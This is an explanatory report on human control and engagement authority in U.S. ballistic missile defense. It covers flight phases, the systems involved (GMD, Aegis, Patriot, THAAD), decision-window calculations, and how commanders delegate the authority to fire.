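# Engagement Authority and Human Control in Automated Ballistic Missile Defense

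## From missile launch to interception: the steps and the systems

Ballistic missile defense means finding a ballistic missile in flight and destroying it, or the warhead it carries, before it lands. A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts, moving almost entirely under gravity and air resistance. A computer with good measurements can therefore predict where it will land, and an interceptor can fly to meet it on the way. Modern defenses consist of infrared satellites, radars, interceptor missiles and the command networks that join them. Software does most of the detecting, tracking and planning. People hold engagement authority, which is the right to decide to fire on a particular target. How much people do between launch and intercept varies widely between systems, and they do much of their part beforehand, when commanders write the orders and settings that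 the software will follow.

### The phases of flight

American doctrine divides a ballistic missile's flight into boost, midcourse and terminal phases. One public account is the U.S. Army field manual *Army Global Missile Defense Operations* (August 2023), which replaced a March 2014 edition.

The boost phase runs from launch until the engines stop. The Army puts it at less than 300 seconds in its manual, ending below an altitude of 300 kilometers. The Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon body that develops most American missile defenses, has put the window for an intercept at one to five minutes. The exhaust is bright and hot, so satellites detect it easily, and a hit at this stage would destroy booster and warhead together. But the interceptor must be launched from nearby, and according to the manual the United States has no dedicated boost-phase interceptor. The agency's director told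 a House subcommittee in April 2026 that it is working with the Space Force on interceptors in orbit for this purpose (Collins, 2026).

Midcourse begins when the engines burn out. On most longer-range missiles, the reentry vehicle, which holds the warhead, then separates and coasts through space, for up to 35 minutes for an intercontinental missile. This phase gives the defense the most time to intercept, but it is also the most confusing. There is no air to slow light decoys more than the heavy warhead, so decoys, spent fuel tanks and debris all travel along with it.

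The terminal phase starts when the reentry vehicle returns to the atmosphere. For intermediate-range and intercontinental missiles, the Army says this phase lasts 60 to 120 seconds, with the vehicle traveling at more than 14,000 miles per hour, or about six kilometers per second. This is the last chance to intercept, and debris from an interception falls near the place under attack.

Shorter-range missiles have shorter flights, and a missile's range also determines which system can engage it. The Army classifies ballistic missiles as close-range (up to 300 kilometers), short-range (300 to 1,000), medium-range (1,000 to 3,000), intermediate-range (3,000 to 5,500) and intercontinental (over 5,500). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) uses "medium-range" for everything from 1,000 to 5,500 kilometers, so official documents can label the same missile differently.

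### The chain of an engagement

Infrared satellites usually give the first sign of a launch. A ground center uses their data to estimate the launch point, the missile type and, roughly at first, the point of impact. It sends these estimates to operations centers and to fire control (the computers and crews that use sensor data to launch and guide the interceptor). Radars then search the part of the sky where the missile is expected. Software detects the missile, though a person has often shaped the search in advance. For the forward-based AN/TPY-2, an Army radar placed within view of likely launch areas, a sensor manager picks the search plan from ready-made profiles.

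Tracking also depends on software. A track is the system's running estimate of one object's position and velocity, together with its classification. Several radars may follow the same object, each with its own track, and the network software then combines these into one. An uncorrected velocity error of one meter per second shifts the predicted position by roughly two kilometers over 35 minutes of coasting (straight-line arithmetic, ignoring what gravity does to the error). The radars therefore keep refining the track long after the first firing plan exists.

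Next the software has to identify the object. The U.S. Army separates classification, which sorts objects into broad kinds such as warhead-like or tank-like, from discrimination, which picks out the actual warhead from the objects flying beside it. Low-frequency radars cover wide areas and can classify objects. Discrimination requires finer images, and the high-frequency radars that produce them cover a narrow slice of sky. The Sea-based X-band Radar, which rides on a converted oil platform, has a viewing arc of 25 degrees. *Sensors and Command and Control*, a chapter from the Washington think tank CSIS with data from about 2017, compares this to looking through a drinking straw. The forward-based AN/TPY-2 can tell warheads from debris for Aegis ships but not for homeland defense, because of where it is relative to the point at which the reentry vehicle separates. In normal conditions the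 AN/TPY-2 classifies objects with no operator involved. An error at this stage carries through every later step, and the software can compute an accurate intercept of an empty fuel tank.

Software also predicts the impact point, using the track. The prediction is most reliable for a warhead that falls without maneuvering. Some reentry vehicles can maneuver, and Collins told Congress that defenders must now assume every threatening missile can do so in all phases of flight. If he is right, the predicted impact point remains provisional for longer than in textbook descriptions.

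People mostly decide before the launch which impact points matter. Commanders draw up a prioritized list of critical assets, and from it a list of the ones they will defend. Planners then mark the areas to defend in the fire control system. During an attack, the software compares the predicted impact point with those areas, and the crew checks the result against the engagement criteria, the conditions their commanders have set for opening fire.

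The software also pairs interceptors with targets, which is known as weapon-target assignment. It calculates whether an interceptor can reach the target and, if so, when it would have to launch, within limits that people have set, such as how many interceptors to keep in reserve. Operators can change the allocation during the battle.

Authorizing the shot is the step that doctrine most firmly assigns to a person. In homeland defense, that person is the weapons release authority. The fire control director asks them for permission to launch interceptors once the threat meets the engagement criteria, and the permission covers only that threat. In regional defense, commanders often delegate this authority before an attack to people closer to the launchers.

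Permission to engage and the launch itself are separate steps. In Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which defends the U.S. homeland, crews start an engagement sequence for each threat once they have permission. The fire control software then carries out the firing plan automatically.

No human steers the interceptor. Fire control sends it updated target data in flight, and in the homeland system the kill vehicle (the part that separates from the booster and strikes the target) uses its own sensors to identify the likely warhead in the cluster and maneuvers into its path. Most American interceptors destroy the target by colliding with it ("hit-to-kill"). Others explode nearby and spray it with fragments, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact sheet* (2021).

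The last step is kill assessment, which uses sensor data to judge whether the intercept destroyed the warhead. Software produces the estimate, and people decide how to respond, partly in advance through the firing doctrine, which sets how many interceptors to fire at a target and in what order. A better estimate can save interceptors. In 2016 James Syring, then the agency's director, justified the Long Range Discrimination Radar, a new radar in Alaska, partly by arguing that more confidence about hits would let crews fire fewer shots. Collins reported that the military has since accepted the radar for operations.

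### The systems

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) protects the United States against a limited attack by long-range missiles, such as North Korea might launch. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and Army crews operate its fire control for U.S. Northern Command, the headquarters responsible for homeland defense. The Pentagon says GMD could not defeat a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to the Congressional Research Service.

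Aegis is the combat system of U.S. Navy cruisers and destroyers. Ships with the missile defense version engage short- to intermediate-range ballistic missiles, and their main interceptor, the SM-3, hits these missiles above the atmosphere. Aegis Ashore uses much the same radar, software and interceptors at sites on land in Romania and Poland to protect NATO allies and American forces in Europe.

Patriot is the Army's mobile system for defending specific sites such as airfields and ports. It engages shorter-range ballistic missiles in their terminal phase, as well as aircraft and cruise missiles. Army air defense battalions operate it, as do other countries, including Ukraine.

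Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) covers a larger area than Patriot and intercepts short-, medium- and intermediate-range missiles late in flight, inside or just outside the atmosphere. A U.S. Army battery has about 90 soldiers, six launchers and 48 interceptors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) System* (2026). The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia also have THAAD batteries.

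Command and Control, Battle Management, and Communications (C2BMC) is a network that combines data from many sensors into one picture of the missiles in flight. Staffs at the major regional commands use it to plan and follow a defense against ballistic missiles of any range, but it fires no weapons itself. Collins credits C2BMC with allowing Aegis, THAAD and Israeli systems in the Middle East to engage missiles beyond the reach of their own radars.

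The Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS) is the Army's common fire control and command system for air and missile defense units, from the platoon upward. It is replacing the command posts that only Patriot units use.

### In the loop and on the loop

In discussions of automated weapons, a person is "in the loop" if they must approve each engagement, and "on the loop" if the software can carry out an engagement by itself while they supervise and can intervene.

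GMD has a human in the loop. Its computers may have a complete firing plan ready, but no interceptor launches until the weapons release authority gives permission to engage that threat. A Patriot battery in automatic mode has a human on the loop. The software fires when a target meets its criteria unless an operator acts to stop it. The same battery can also run in semi-automatic mode, where the software recommends an engagement and a person must order it. "In the loop" and "on the loop" therefore describe how a system is operated, which a crew can change without changing the equipment.

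The U.S. Army uses a looser term, "human-in-control", and states that trained personnel must control the release of interceptors to prevent any automated or unauthorized launch. Read literally, this would rule out Patriot's automatic mode. The requirement probably describes GMD, since the surrounding pages closely follow GMD procedures, and it does not reliably reflect practice at every battery.

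American policy does not require a human in the loop either. It is set by the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed as the latest edition in March 2026. The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, complains that people constantly cite a human-in-the-loop rule that does not exist (Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). For missile defense, the 2012 edition had already allowed supervised automatic fire in the local defense of manned bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for operators to handle. The wording may change again, since Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*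 refers to a pending update.

### Who calls it hostile, who fires, who can stop it

It is hard to say who is in control during an attack, partly because control involves several decisions, which different people or automated systems may make.

One decision is whether an object is hostile. For a ballistic missile, software largely computes the answer from where the object was launched, whether it looks like a warhead and whether it will land in a defended area. An aircraft is harder to classify because it may be friendly or civilian and may change course. People contribute mainly by writing the criteria, and crews may not have time to question how the software has applied them.

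Whoever holds engagement authority decides whether to fire. That may be a senior commander far away or, after delegation, an officer at the battery or aboard the ship. This person may agree that a missile is hostile and still decline to fire, for instance because it will come down in the sea or because interceptors are in short supply.

Stopping a launch requires less authority than ordering one. A GMD crew can withhold an interceptor if it finds that the engagement criteria are not met, but it is not authorized to launch one on its own. In automatic mode, a launch can be stopped only if someone is watching the right track and acts before the interceptor leaves the launcher.

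Automatic mode also moves the decision to fire earlier. The commander who permits the mode and the crew that switches it on agree, before any particular target exists, to fire on anything that meets the criteria. If the software then misclassifies an object, only the operator at the console can still correct the mistake, and that operator may have had no part in writing the criteria or choosing the mode.

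## How much time there is to decide

An operator who notices a software mistake still needs time to act on it. Four quantities determine how much time is available, and the operator cannot control most of them.

Count in seconds from the moment the attacking missile lifts off. At some point it becomes too late for an intercept to protect the target, and the interceptor has to leave early enough to arrive before then. Nobody can sensibly order a shot until the sensors have a firm track, meaning one accurate enough to aim an interceptor. The computers also need time to work out the firing plan, and the launcher needs time to respond. The remainder is the decision window:

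*decision window = latest useful intercept − interceptor flight time − time of firm track − computing and launch delay*

Two examples show how widely the result varies. The inputs are round, illustrative numbers and describe no real system.

Suppose the latest useful intercept of an intercontinental missile comes at 1,500 seconds, the interceptor flies for 600 seconds, and the radars have a firm track at 300 seconds. The interceptor must launch by 900 seconds, which leaves 900 − 300 = 600 seconds, or ten minutes, to decide.

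Suppose the latest useful intercept of a short-range missile comes at 290 seconds, the interceptor flies for 20 seconds, and the track becomes firm at 240 seconds. The interceptor must launch by 270 seconds, which leaves 290 − 20 − 240 = 30 seconds to decide.

Both calculations assume no computing or launch delay. A ten-second delay would take up less than 2 percent of the longer window but a third of the shorter one. If the track became firm 30 seconds late, the commander facing the intercontinental missile would still have nine and a half minutes, while the crew facing the short-range missile would have no time left to decide. In both cases, the first order has to come earlier if the defense wants time to see the result of the first shot before firing a second.

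### Flight times by class of missile

The time available to decide cannot exceed the missile's total flight time, which depends mostly on range. For a warhead that coasts along the path requiring the least energy, flight time at ranges up to about 1,000 kilometers is within roughly 5 percent of √(2R/g), where R is the range and g is the acceleration due to gravity, so a missile with four times the range flies for only about twice as long. The table applies the full orbital calculation, on a round Earth, to the U.S. Army's range classes. It leaves out air resistance and the time the engines take to build up speed, so real flights last somewhat longer.

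| Class | Range (km) | Calculated flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Close-range | up to 300 | up to 4 minutes |
| Short-range | 300–1,000 | 4–8 minutes |
| Medium-range | 1,000–3,000 | 8–15 minutes |
| Intermediate-range | 3,000–5,500 | 15–22 minutes |
| Intercontinental | over 5,500 | over 22 minutes (34 at 11,000 km) |

An attacker can shorten these times by flying the missile on a lower, flatter path, which reduces its range, or lengthen them by lofting it higher.

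Published flight times for intercontinental missiles differ enough to matter to a commander. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists and engineers, a missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to travel the 11,000 kilometers to Boston. *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense* (Hensley, Caviness and colleagues, 2015) puts an intercontinental flight at less than 30 minutes. The calculation above gives 34 minutes for the distance to Boston, without allowing for the time the engines take to build up speed. An intercept at 1,500 seconds would come 15 minutes before impact on the longer published estimate and less than five minutes before impact on the shorter one.

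For intermediate range, *The United Kingdom* (2026), from the London defense institute RUSI, gives a headline figure of 20 minutes to intercept a missile fired from Iran at Britain. That fits the calculated 18 minutes of coasting over 4,000 kilometers, roughly the distance from northwestern Iran to London. But the 20 minutes cover the whole flight, and a commander would have only part of that time to decide.

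The best-known recent case at shorter range is Iran's attack on Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar, in June 2025. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the Patriot crews there expected to have about 120 seconds to succeed or fail, apparently counting from the moment the missiles came into view. If an interceptor needs 20 of those seconds, the crews had 100 left to divide among several incoming missiles. *Trump Said He OK'd Iran's Plan to Strike Al Udeid* (2025) quotes Caine as saying that they had "only seconds to make complex decisions." He was praising the crews, so these are not measurements, but they are consistent with the second worked example.

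### Hypersonic gliders

A hypersonic glider rides up on a rocket, separates, and glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, steering as it goes. It can take longer than a ballistic missile to cover the same distance but still leave the defense less time to decide.

Because the Earth is curved, a ground radar sees a low-flying glider later in its flight than a ballistic warhead. If the target is 2,000 kilometers from the launch site and has a radar beside it, a ballistic warhead on the lowest-energy path climbs to about 460 kilometers and arrives in just under 12 minutes. The radar has it above the horizon for about ten of those minutes. A glider covering the same distance at an illustrative height of 40 kilometers and average speed of two kilometers per second takes nearly 17 minutes, but it rises above the radar's horizon only when it is about 700 kilometers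 away, with roughly six minutes left. Sensors farther forward or in orbit can recover much of the difference.

Steering causes a second problem that extra sensors do not solve. The formula assumes that a firm track stays good enough to aim by, but a glider may turn after the computer has found a firing solution, and the crew may then have to wait for another. The physicists' study excluded gliders from its calculations, noting that North Korea had tested a glider-like warhead only on medium-range missiles, and judged that defending against such weapons would probably be much harder.

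### Boost-phase interception

Interest in hitting missiles while their engines are still burning revived in January 2025, when President Trump ordered a homeland defense, later called Golden Dome, that was to include orbiting interceptors for this purpose. But the engines burn for less than 300 seconds, and every term in the formula has to fit within that time.

The decision has to be made in less time than the missile's engines burn. The latest useful intercept comes before they stop, when the missile has gained enough speed for its warhead to reach an American city. The defense does not know which city the attacker has chosen, so it has to plan for the one that comes within range first.

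In its technical supplement, the American Physical Society (2025) modeled two North Korean missiles: the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds, and the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, which burns for 170. The main study puts the latest useful intercept at about 260 seconds for the Hwasong-15 and 145 for the Hwasong-18, and the firing solution at about 65 and 45 seconds. That leaves about 195 and 100 seconds, respectively, for both the interceptor's flight and any human deliberation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* gives nearly the same range, about 100 to 200 seconds, based partly on the same work.

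Interceptors must also be based somewhere safe, typically 500 kilometers or more from the point of intercept. An interceptor that accelerates steadily to five kilometers per second over 50 seconds covers 125 kilometers in that time and needs another 75 seconds for the remaining 375. The flight takes 125 seconds, but only 100 are available, so the decision window for the Hwasong-18 is minus 25 seconds. This rough estimate is optimistic because it ignores the pull of gravity after the interceptor's engine stops.

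The study's fuller model gives similar results. A Hwasong-18 heading for Boston from north-central North Korea could not be intercepted from any safe position, even if the interceptor launched as soon as a firing solution existed. A Hwasong-15 could be intercepted from a strip of sea off North Korea's east coast, but only if the country's air and sea defenses reach no farther than 100 kilometers offshore. Allowing 30 seconds to decide would shrink the radius of the usable area by about 120 kilometers.

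Putting interceptors in orbit avoids the problem of where to station them, but each one is overhead only briefly, so the defense needs a great many. Allowing time for a human decision raises that number further. A 30-second pause shortens the distance each interceptor can cover, and the area it protects shrinks roughly with the square of that distance. The effect is greatest against solid-fuel missiles, which leave interceptors the least flying time even without a pause.

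| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed with no time to decide | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 4 Hwasong-15 | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 Hwasong-15 | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18 | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These estimates from the American Physical Society assume that interceptors never fail and that the enemy uses no countermeasures, and they exclude the defense of Alaska and the northernmost American cities. The society estimates that the 5,500-interceptor system would initially cost $100 billion to $180 billion, though it accepts that cheaper launches could cut such figures by a factor of ten or more.

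People need the 30 seconds of what the study calls "decision time" to check whether the launch is an ICBM, a different kind of missile or a decoy meant to draw fire, and whether the defense itself is working properly. Many of the intercepts would take place over China, and spent stages and missed shots would come down there or in Russia. If a system that fires almost automatically mistook a satellite launch for an attack, it would send a volley of rockets over a nuclear power.

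Attackers can also shorten the time a missile's engines burn. According to a 2026 talk at an American Physical Society meeting, *The "Golden Dome"*, a 150-second burn is enough for a missile from the nearest Russian base to reach Seattle, and designers could make it shorter. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) gives such countermeasures as one reason to reject orbital interceptors altogether. A 2012 National Academies study found that detection often leaves as little as a minute before the engines stop, and the physics has changed little since. Better sensors and machine learning might find the firing solution sooner, according to the society, but nobody has yet quantified the gain.

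### What uses the window up

The satellites send an alert within seconds of seeing a missile's heat, according to a former U.S. Air Force officer in Millennium Post's *Eyes in the sky, radars on the ground*. Confident detection comes later, about 30 to 45 seconds after launch in the physicists' model. This time passes before there is a firm track, so it does not directly shorten the decision window. A well-drilled staff can use it to get the right people on the line.

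Voice reports take up a large share of a short window. At about 150 words a minute, a 25-word report takes ten seconds, and repeating it back to confirm it takes another ten. This exchange would take two-thirds of the 30-second window in the example. Passing the same report to a second headquarters would bring the total to 40 seconds, too late to fire. Against an intercontinental missile, the same two exchanges would take less than a tenth of the time available.

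Homeland defense therefore allows time for a conference, but only a hurried one. According to Hensley and colleagues, the weapons release authority must identify the launch, determine whether it threatens the United States, and decide to engage early enough for the interceptor to reach the warhead while it is still in midcourse. They worried particularly about North Korea's mobile launchers, which can hide until shortly before firing. Without advance intelligence, the first sign of an attack might be the satellite alert.

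Commanders have a reason to wait before launching an interceptor, because radars collect more data for classifying the objects in flight as time passes. But they must authorize the launch before the closest observations are available. In Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the kill vehicle's own sensor can detect the objects only about a minute before impact and cannot make out their shapes until the final few seconds, according to the American Physical Society. By then the interceptor has been in flight for minutes.

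A large salvo leaves a crew less time to decide on each missile. If six missiles arrive together and each allows 30 seconds, a crew that considers them one by one has five seconds for each. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) recounts that Iran left out slower drones and cruise missiles in its October 2024 attack on Israel and relied on larger numbers of ballistic missiles. Israel probably knew from intelligence that an attack was imminent, but it had much less tactical warning once the missiles were in the air.

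### What widens it

The easiest way to gain time is to make decisions before the launch. At Al Udeid, by Caine's account, the crew outside turned a key that handed control of the missiles to the lieutenant in the command vehicle, and then everyone waited. Because the handover took place before the launch, it used none of the two minutes.

Sensors close to the launch site produce a firm track earlier, which lengthens the decision window by the same amount of time. This matters most at short range. An interceptor that flew 10 percent faster would add about 55 seconds to the window in the intercontinental example but less than two seconds in the short-range one. Getting a firm track 30 seconds sooner would add 30 seconds to both, doubling the shorter window.

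Forward radars are also exposed to attack. Satellite images from the 2026 war with Iran, published in The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*, showed damage to the large American early-warning radar in Qatar. The Jerusalem Post reported a strike on an AN/TPY-2 radar in Jordan and warned that such losses could reduce response time. It is unclear whether they did. Dnevni avaz's *Izrael priznao*, a Bosnian report that draws on Haaretz, said that public warning in Israel had fallen to two or three minutes and raised damaged radars as a possible cause. The Israeli military blamed operational factors. The Times of Israel's *IDF operational factors rather than technical issues responsible* called a connection to the radar damage highly unlikely, because Iran had hit the radars days before the short warnings and other attacks that same night had brought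 the usual notice. This timing suggests that the radar damage was not the cause. Civilian alerts are in any case a poor guide to when fire control had its track, since the military can choose when to send them.

The interceptor can also fly on two booster stages instead of three. The standard Ground-based Interceptor cannot release its kill vehicle until all three stages have finished, which rules out intercepts close to the launch site. In a test called FTG-12 on December 11, 2023, the Missile Defense Agency commanded the third stage not to ignite. The kill vehicle separated earlier and destroyed an intermediate-range target (Cutshaw, 2023, *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test*). Soldiers of the 100th Missile Defense Brigade launched the interceptor after the Sea-based X-band Radar had tracked the target and picked it out (The War Zone, *This Is Exactly How The Latest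 Ballistic Missile Defense Test Worked*). An earlier demonstration had shown that operators could choose between two and three stages in real time (New Atlas, *Boeing demonstrates advanced ICBM interceptor missile*).

Two-stage flight improves two terms of the formula. The latest useful intercept comes later, because the interceptor can meet the warhead nearer home, and the flight to that point is shorter. If each changed by 60 seconds in the intercontinental example, the window would grow from 600 to 720 seconds. Collins, the agency's director, described the benefit as more battlespace and additional chances to shoot, in remarks carried by Defence Blog. A commander could use the extra time to take a second shot or to wait longer before the first, but could not use the same seconds for both. Cutshaw gives no figure for the time gained, and the target flew a shorter path than an ICBM would,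 so the test established that the mode works but not how much time it would add in homeland defense.

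## Who holds the authority to fire, and how it is delegated

A crew with 30 seconds to decide has no time to ask a general for permission, so commanders settle before an attack who may order a shot and under what conditions. In American forces overseas, engagement authority starts with the joint force commander, the general or admiral in charge of every service's forces in an operation. Anyone else must receive it by delegation from that commander or someone below them. Homeland defense has a separate, shorter chain under a weapons release authority.

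The main manual on the authority to fire is Joint Publication 3-01. Its newest edition dates from April 6, 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. The previous edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), contains a long public description of the chain of authority, though the new one may differ in places. The U.S. Army (2025) also replaced its December 2020 field manual on air and missile defense, FM 3-01, in August 2025.

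### Identifying, committing, engaging

Joint doctrine divides the steps leading to a shot into separate authorities, which different people can hold. Identification authority is the right to declare what an unknown object is, such as friendly, neutral or hostile. Commit authority allows a commander to move forces against a target but not to fire, as when a controller sends a fighter toward an unknown aircraft. Engagement authority covers only the decision to fire.

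A battery may have permission to shoot at hostile aircraft but still have to wait for another headquarters to identify a particular aircraft as hostile. With ballistic missiles there is usually little wait, because the software applies criteria set in advance. The area air defense commander, who runs air and missile defense for a whole theater, draws up the identification and engagement procedures with the commanders of the various forces, and the joint force commander approves them.

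### The chain in a theater

The table lists who holds engagement authority, from the highest level to the lowest. The upper levels come from the 2017 joint manual and the lower ones from Army manuals.

| Level | Who it usually is | Part in the decision to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Joint force commander | The senior commander of the whole operation | Issues the rules of engagement, approves the air defense plan, delegates authority |
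| Area air defense commander | Usually the commander of the air forces in the operation | Writes the plan and coordinates engagements across the theater |
| Regional and sector commanders | Air Force, Marine or Navy officers, ashore or afloat | Run the defense of one part of the theater with the authority they have received |
| Air defense artillery fire control officer (ADAFCO) | An Army officer who sits with those commanders | Links them to Army units and monitors engagements |
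| Battalion | The headquarters over several batteries | Directs or supervises the batteries' fire |
| Firing battery | The crew with the radar and launchers | Carries out the engagement |

A Patriot or THAAD battery can shoot without the levels above it. The U.S. Army (2020) calls it a fire unit, the smallest group of people and equipment that can complete an engagement from detection to destruction. The higher levels exist to choose among targets, avoid waste, protect friendly aircraft and keep the shooting within the commander's intentions.

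Regions and sectors are optional, and commanders create them mainly in large operations. For ballistic missile defense, they normally draw the boundaries according to predicted impact points. The commander of the sector where a missile is expected to land is therefore responsible for it, even if a radar in another sector detected it first. This works well for a warhead that falls predictably, but a maneuvering one could move from one commander's area to another's while the crews are preparing to fire. That is a good reason to give neighboring sectors the same rules.

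Army batteries answer to two sets of superiors. For administration and operations, they report through Army headquarters to the commander of land forces. They take firing orders from the area air defense commander's chain of command, which the Army supports but is not part of. The Army does not run its own regional or sector command posts, so its units may fire under the direction of an Air Force or Marine control center whose staff know much less about Patriot than about fighters.

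According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, every area, region or sector command that uses Army missile defenses must have an air defense artillery fire control officer (ADAFCO) available around the clock. The ADAFCO is the single point of contact between the Army's fire direction centers and the controlling headquarters, telling the commander what Army units are likely to do in a given situation and relaying coordination from the commander to those units. The ADAFCO can order a shot only if the commander has delegated that authority.

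ADAFCOs work at two levels. One, from the Army's theater missile defense headquarters, sits in the main air operations center and handles intercepts above the atmosphere. Aegis ships and THAAD batteries can reach some of the same missiles there, so without coordination both might fire at one missile and neither at another. This officer needs working voice and data links to the ships, the THAAD battery and the other ADAFCOs. The others come from Army brigades and work in the regions and sectors, where they coordinate Patriot's fire against aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles in their last seconds of flight.

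### Centralized and decentralized control

Army air defenders call it "centralized control" when a higher headquarters assigns each target to a battery. Under decentralized control, which is the normal arrangement, the headquarters monitors its batteries and intervenes only when needed to spread fire sensibly or stop a battery from shooting at a friendly aircraft.

Suppose two batteries cover the same port and each plans to fire two interceptors at the same incoming missile. Under centralized control, the battalion assigns the target to one battery, which saves two interceptors but takes up time on the network. Under decentralized control, both batteries may start to engage, and the battalion has to notice and call one off. In either mode, rules of engagement limit what a crew may shoot at, and they may require even a battery under decentralized control to ask before firing on an aircraft.

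Airmen, however, use the similar phrase "centralized control and decentralized execution" to mean that one commander plans and directs the whole air effort while subordinates decide how to carry out their parts. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) describes how modern communications make it tempting for senior commanders to control individual missions from a distance, as several had tried to do in recent operations. The Air Force judged that this might not work in a hard, fast-changing fight and was seldom if ever appropriate for counterair operations, which include missile defense.

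### Why authority against ballistic missiles usually sits lower

Authority to fire is delegated further down for ballistic missiles than for aircraft, mainly because missiles leave less time. In the short-range example, passing a report up through two headquarters took longer than the crew had, even before an answer could come back down. An aircraft is slower and often visible for longer, so a crew usually has time to ask for permission and act on the answer.

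Aircraft are also harder to identify than ballistic missiles, and a sector headquarters is better placed to identify them than a crew in a van because it can consult flight plans and other radars, or send a fighter to look. A ballistic missile heading for a defended base has nobody on board and few innocent explanations. If the crew fires by mistake, for instance at a spent fuel tank, it usually wastes only an interceptor, although debris can still hurt people on the ground.

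Williams (2011), in *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control*, made a similar argument about ships. A retired vice admiral writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, he noted that a ship may have only seconds to engage a missile, so its captain may have to hold engagement authority. But he added that strategic considerations could move that authority up to the highest level. Some intercepts are politically dangerous even when the target's identification is certain, such as shooting down a test missile over international waters. Defenses against longer-range missiles also leave more time to ask for permission. The general rule is therefore a better guide for a Patriot battery than for a ship that can hit missiles in space on their way to another country.

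Because the rules differ between aircraft and missiles, the software's classification affects who decides whether to fire. If it labels an aircraft as a missile, the battery decides, under the shorter deadline for missiles. The people best able to recognize the error may not hear about it in time.

### Pre-delegation step by step

Pre-delegation means giving a subordinate permission, before any attack, to fire under stated conditions. The joint force commander first issues rules of engagement. The area air defense commander then writes a plan with detailed weapons control and engagement procedures, which the joint force commander must approve. The list of defended assets determines which impact points matter. Each unit's orders then need to name the kinds of threat the permission covers, the number of interceptors the crew may use, the officer who holds the authority, and the superior who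 can withdraw it.

Under a hypothetical order, the officers of a Patriot battery with 32 interceptors ready to fire may engage, without asking their battalion, any ballistic missile predicted to land on an airfield or a port. They are to fire two interceptors at each missile and keep eight in reserve, which allows (32 − 8) ÷ 2 = 12 engagements. To engage a thirteenth missile, they must ask the battalion for permission to use the reserve.

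The same order covers several other cases. The battery does not fire at a missile that will fall in open desert. The permission does not extend to an aircraft approaching the port, however threatening it looks, so engaging one needs a decision under different rules. The battery also does not fire at a missile heading for a town that it could protect but that is not on the list. This case is uncomfortable because whoever wrote the order chose to leave the town undefended, perhaps months earlier and perhaps without thinking of it.

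A pre-delegated permission ends when one of its conditions no longer holds, such as when the battery is down to its reserve, and a careful commander may also give it an expiry date. Superiors can withdraw it too, because of a ceasefire, new rules of engagement or a shortage of interceptors. A separate emergency order to hold fire applies to engagements already under way. It requires crews to stop shooting and, where the equipment allows, prevent interceptors in flight from reaching the target. Withdrawals and hold-fire orders take effect only if they reach the crew. In a theater headquarters, a fire control watch officer, who may be an ADAFCO, is responsible for passing updated firing orders to the units.

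The Navy has a looser version called command by negation. Subordinates act on their own judgment within the commander's stated intentions and report what they are doing, and the commander intervenes only to forbid it. In 2010 the Navy made this principle central to its proposals for missile defense. It suits engagements that last seconds, although the commander will often be too late to object.

### Self-defense and lost communications

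Crews always keep the right to defend themselves. The U.S. Air Force describes self-defense as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapons control procedures. Special instructions for each operation normally specify whether it extends to defending others.

Missile defense needs delegated authority because a unit's right of self-defense may cover few of its engagements. If a battery occupies a circle two kilometers in radius and defends one 20 kilometers in radius, its own position is one percent of the defended area (2² ÷ 20²). A right of self-defense that covered only the battery would let the crew fire at very few of the missiles they were sent to stop. The same limit would apply to an Aegis ship firing at a missile in space that is bound for a city ashore, since the missile is no danger to the ship.

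Crews can also make mistakes when they fire in self-defense. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and that the crew fired in self-defense. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio relay through another battery and had a poorer picture of the airspace than they should have had.

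American doctrine has long treated a unit that loses all contact with higher headquarters as operating autonomously. Its commander takes over responsibility for controlling the weapons and engaging hostile targets, still within the rules of engagement. The ADAFCO is responsible for knowing in advance how those rules limit an autonomous Army unit, so that others in the sector can be told what the unit is likely to do and pilots can keep clear of it.

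Pre-delegation lets such a battery keep firing when its radio link breaks, which it could not do if every shot required a superior's approval. The corresponding risk is that a crew out of contact will fire when its superior wants it to hold. This risk is greatest under command by negation, where a captain may take silence for consent while the admiral is trying to call off the shot. Orders can reduce it by stating what a crew should do once contact is lost, for instance by allowing it to fire only at ballistic missiles. Williams considered the Navy's dependence on existing networks the essential problem in its missile defense command and wanted links that could survive attack.

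### The North Korean launches of July 2009

Over the weekend of July 4, 2009, North Korea launched seven ballistic missiles, which fell in the Sea of Japan. According to Williams, the launches prompted much discussion between the Secretary of Defense and his combatant commanders, the senior officers who each run American operations in one region. They found a clear policy on who could release interceptors against a missile headed for the United States, but none for shorter-range missiles aimed at anything else.

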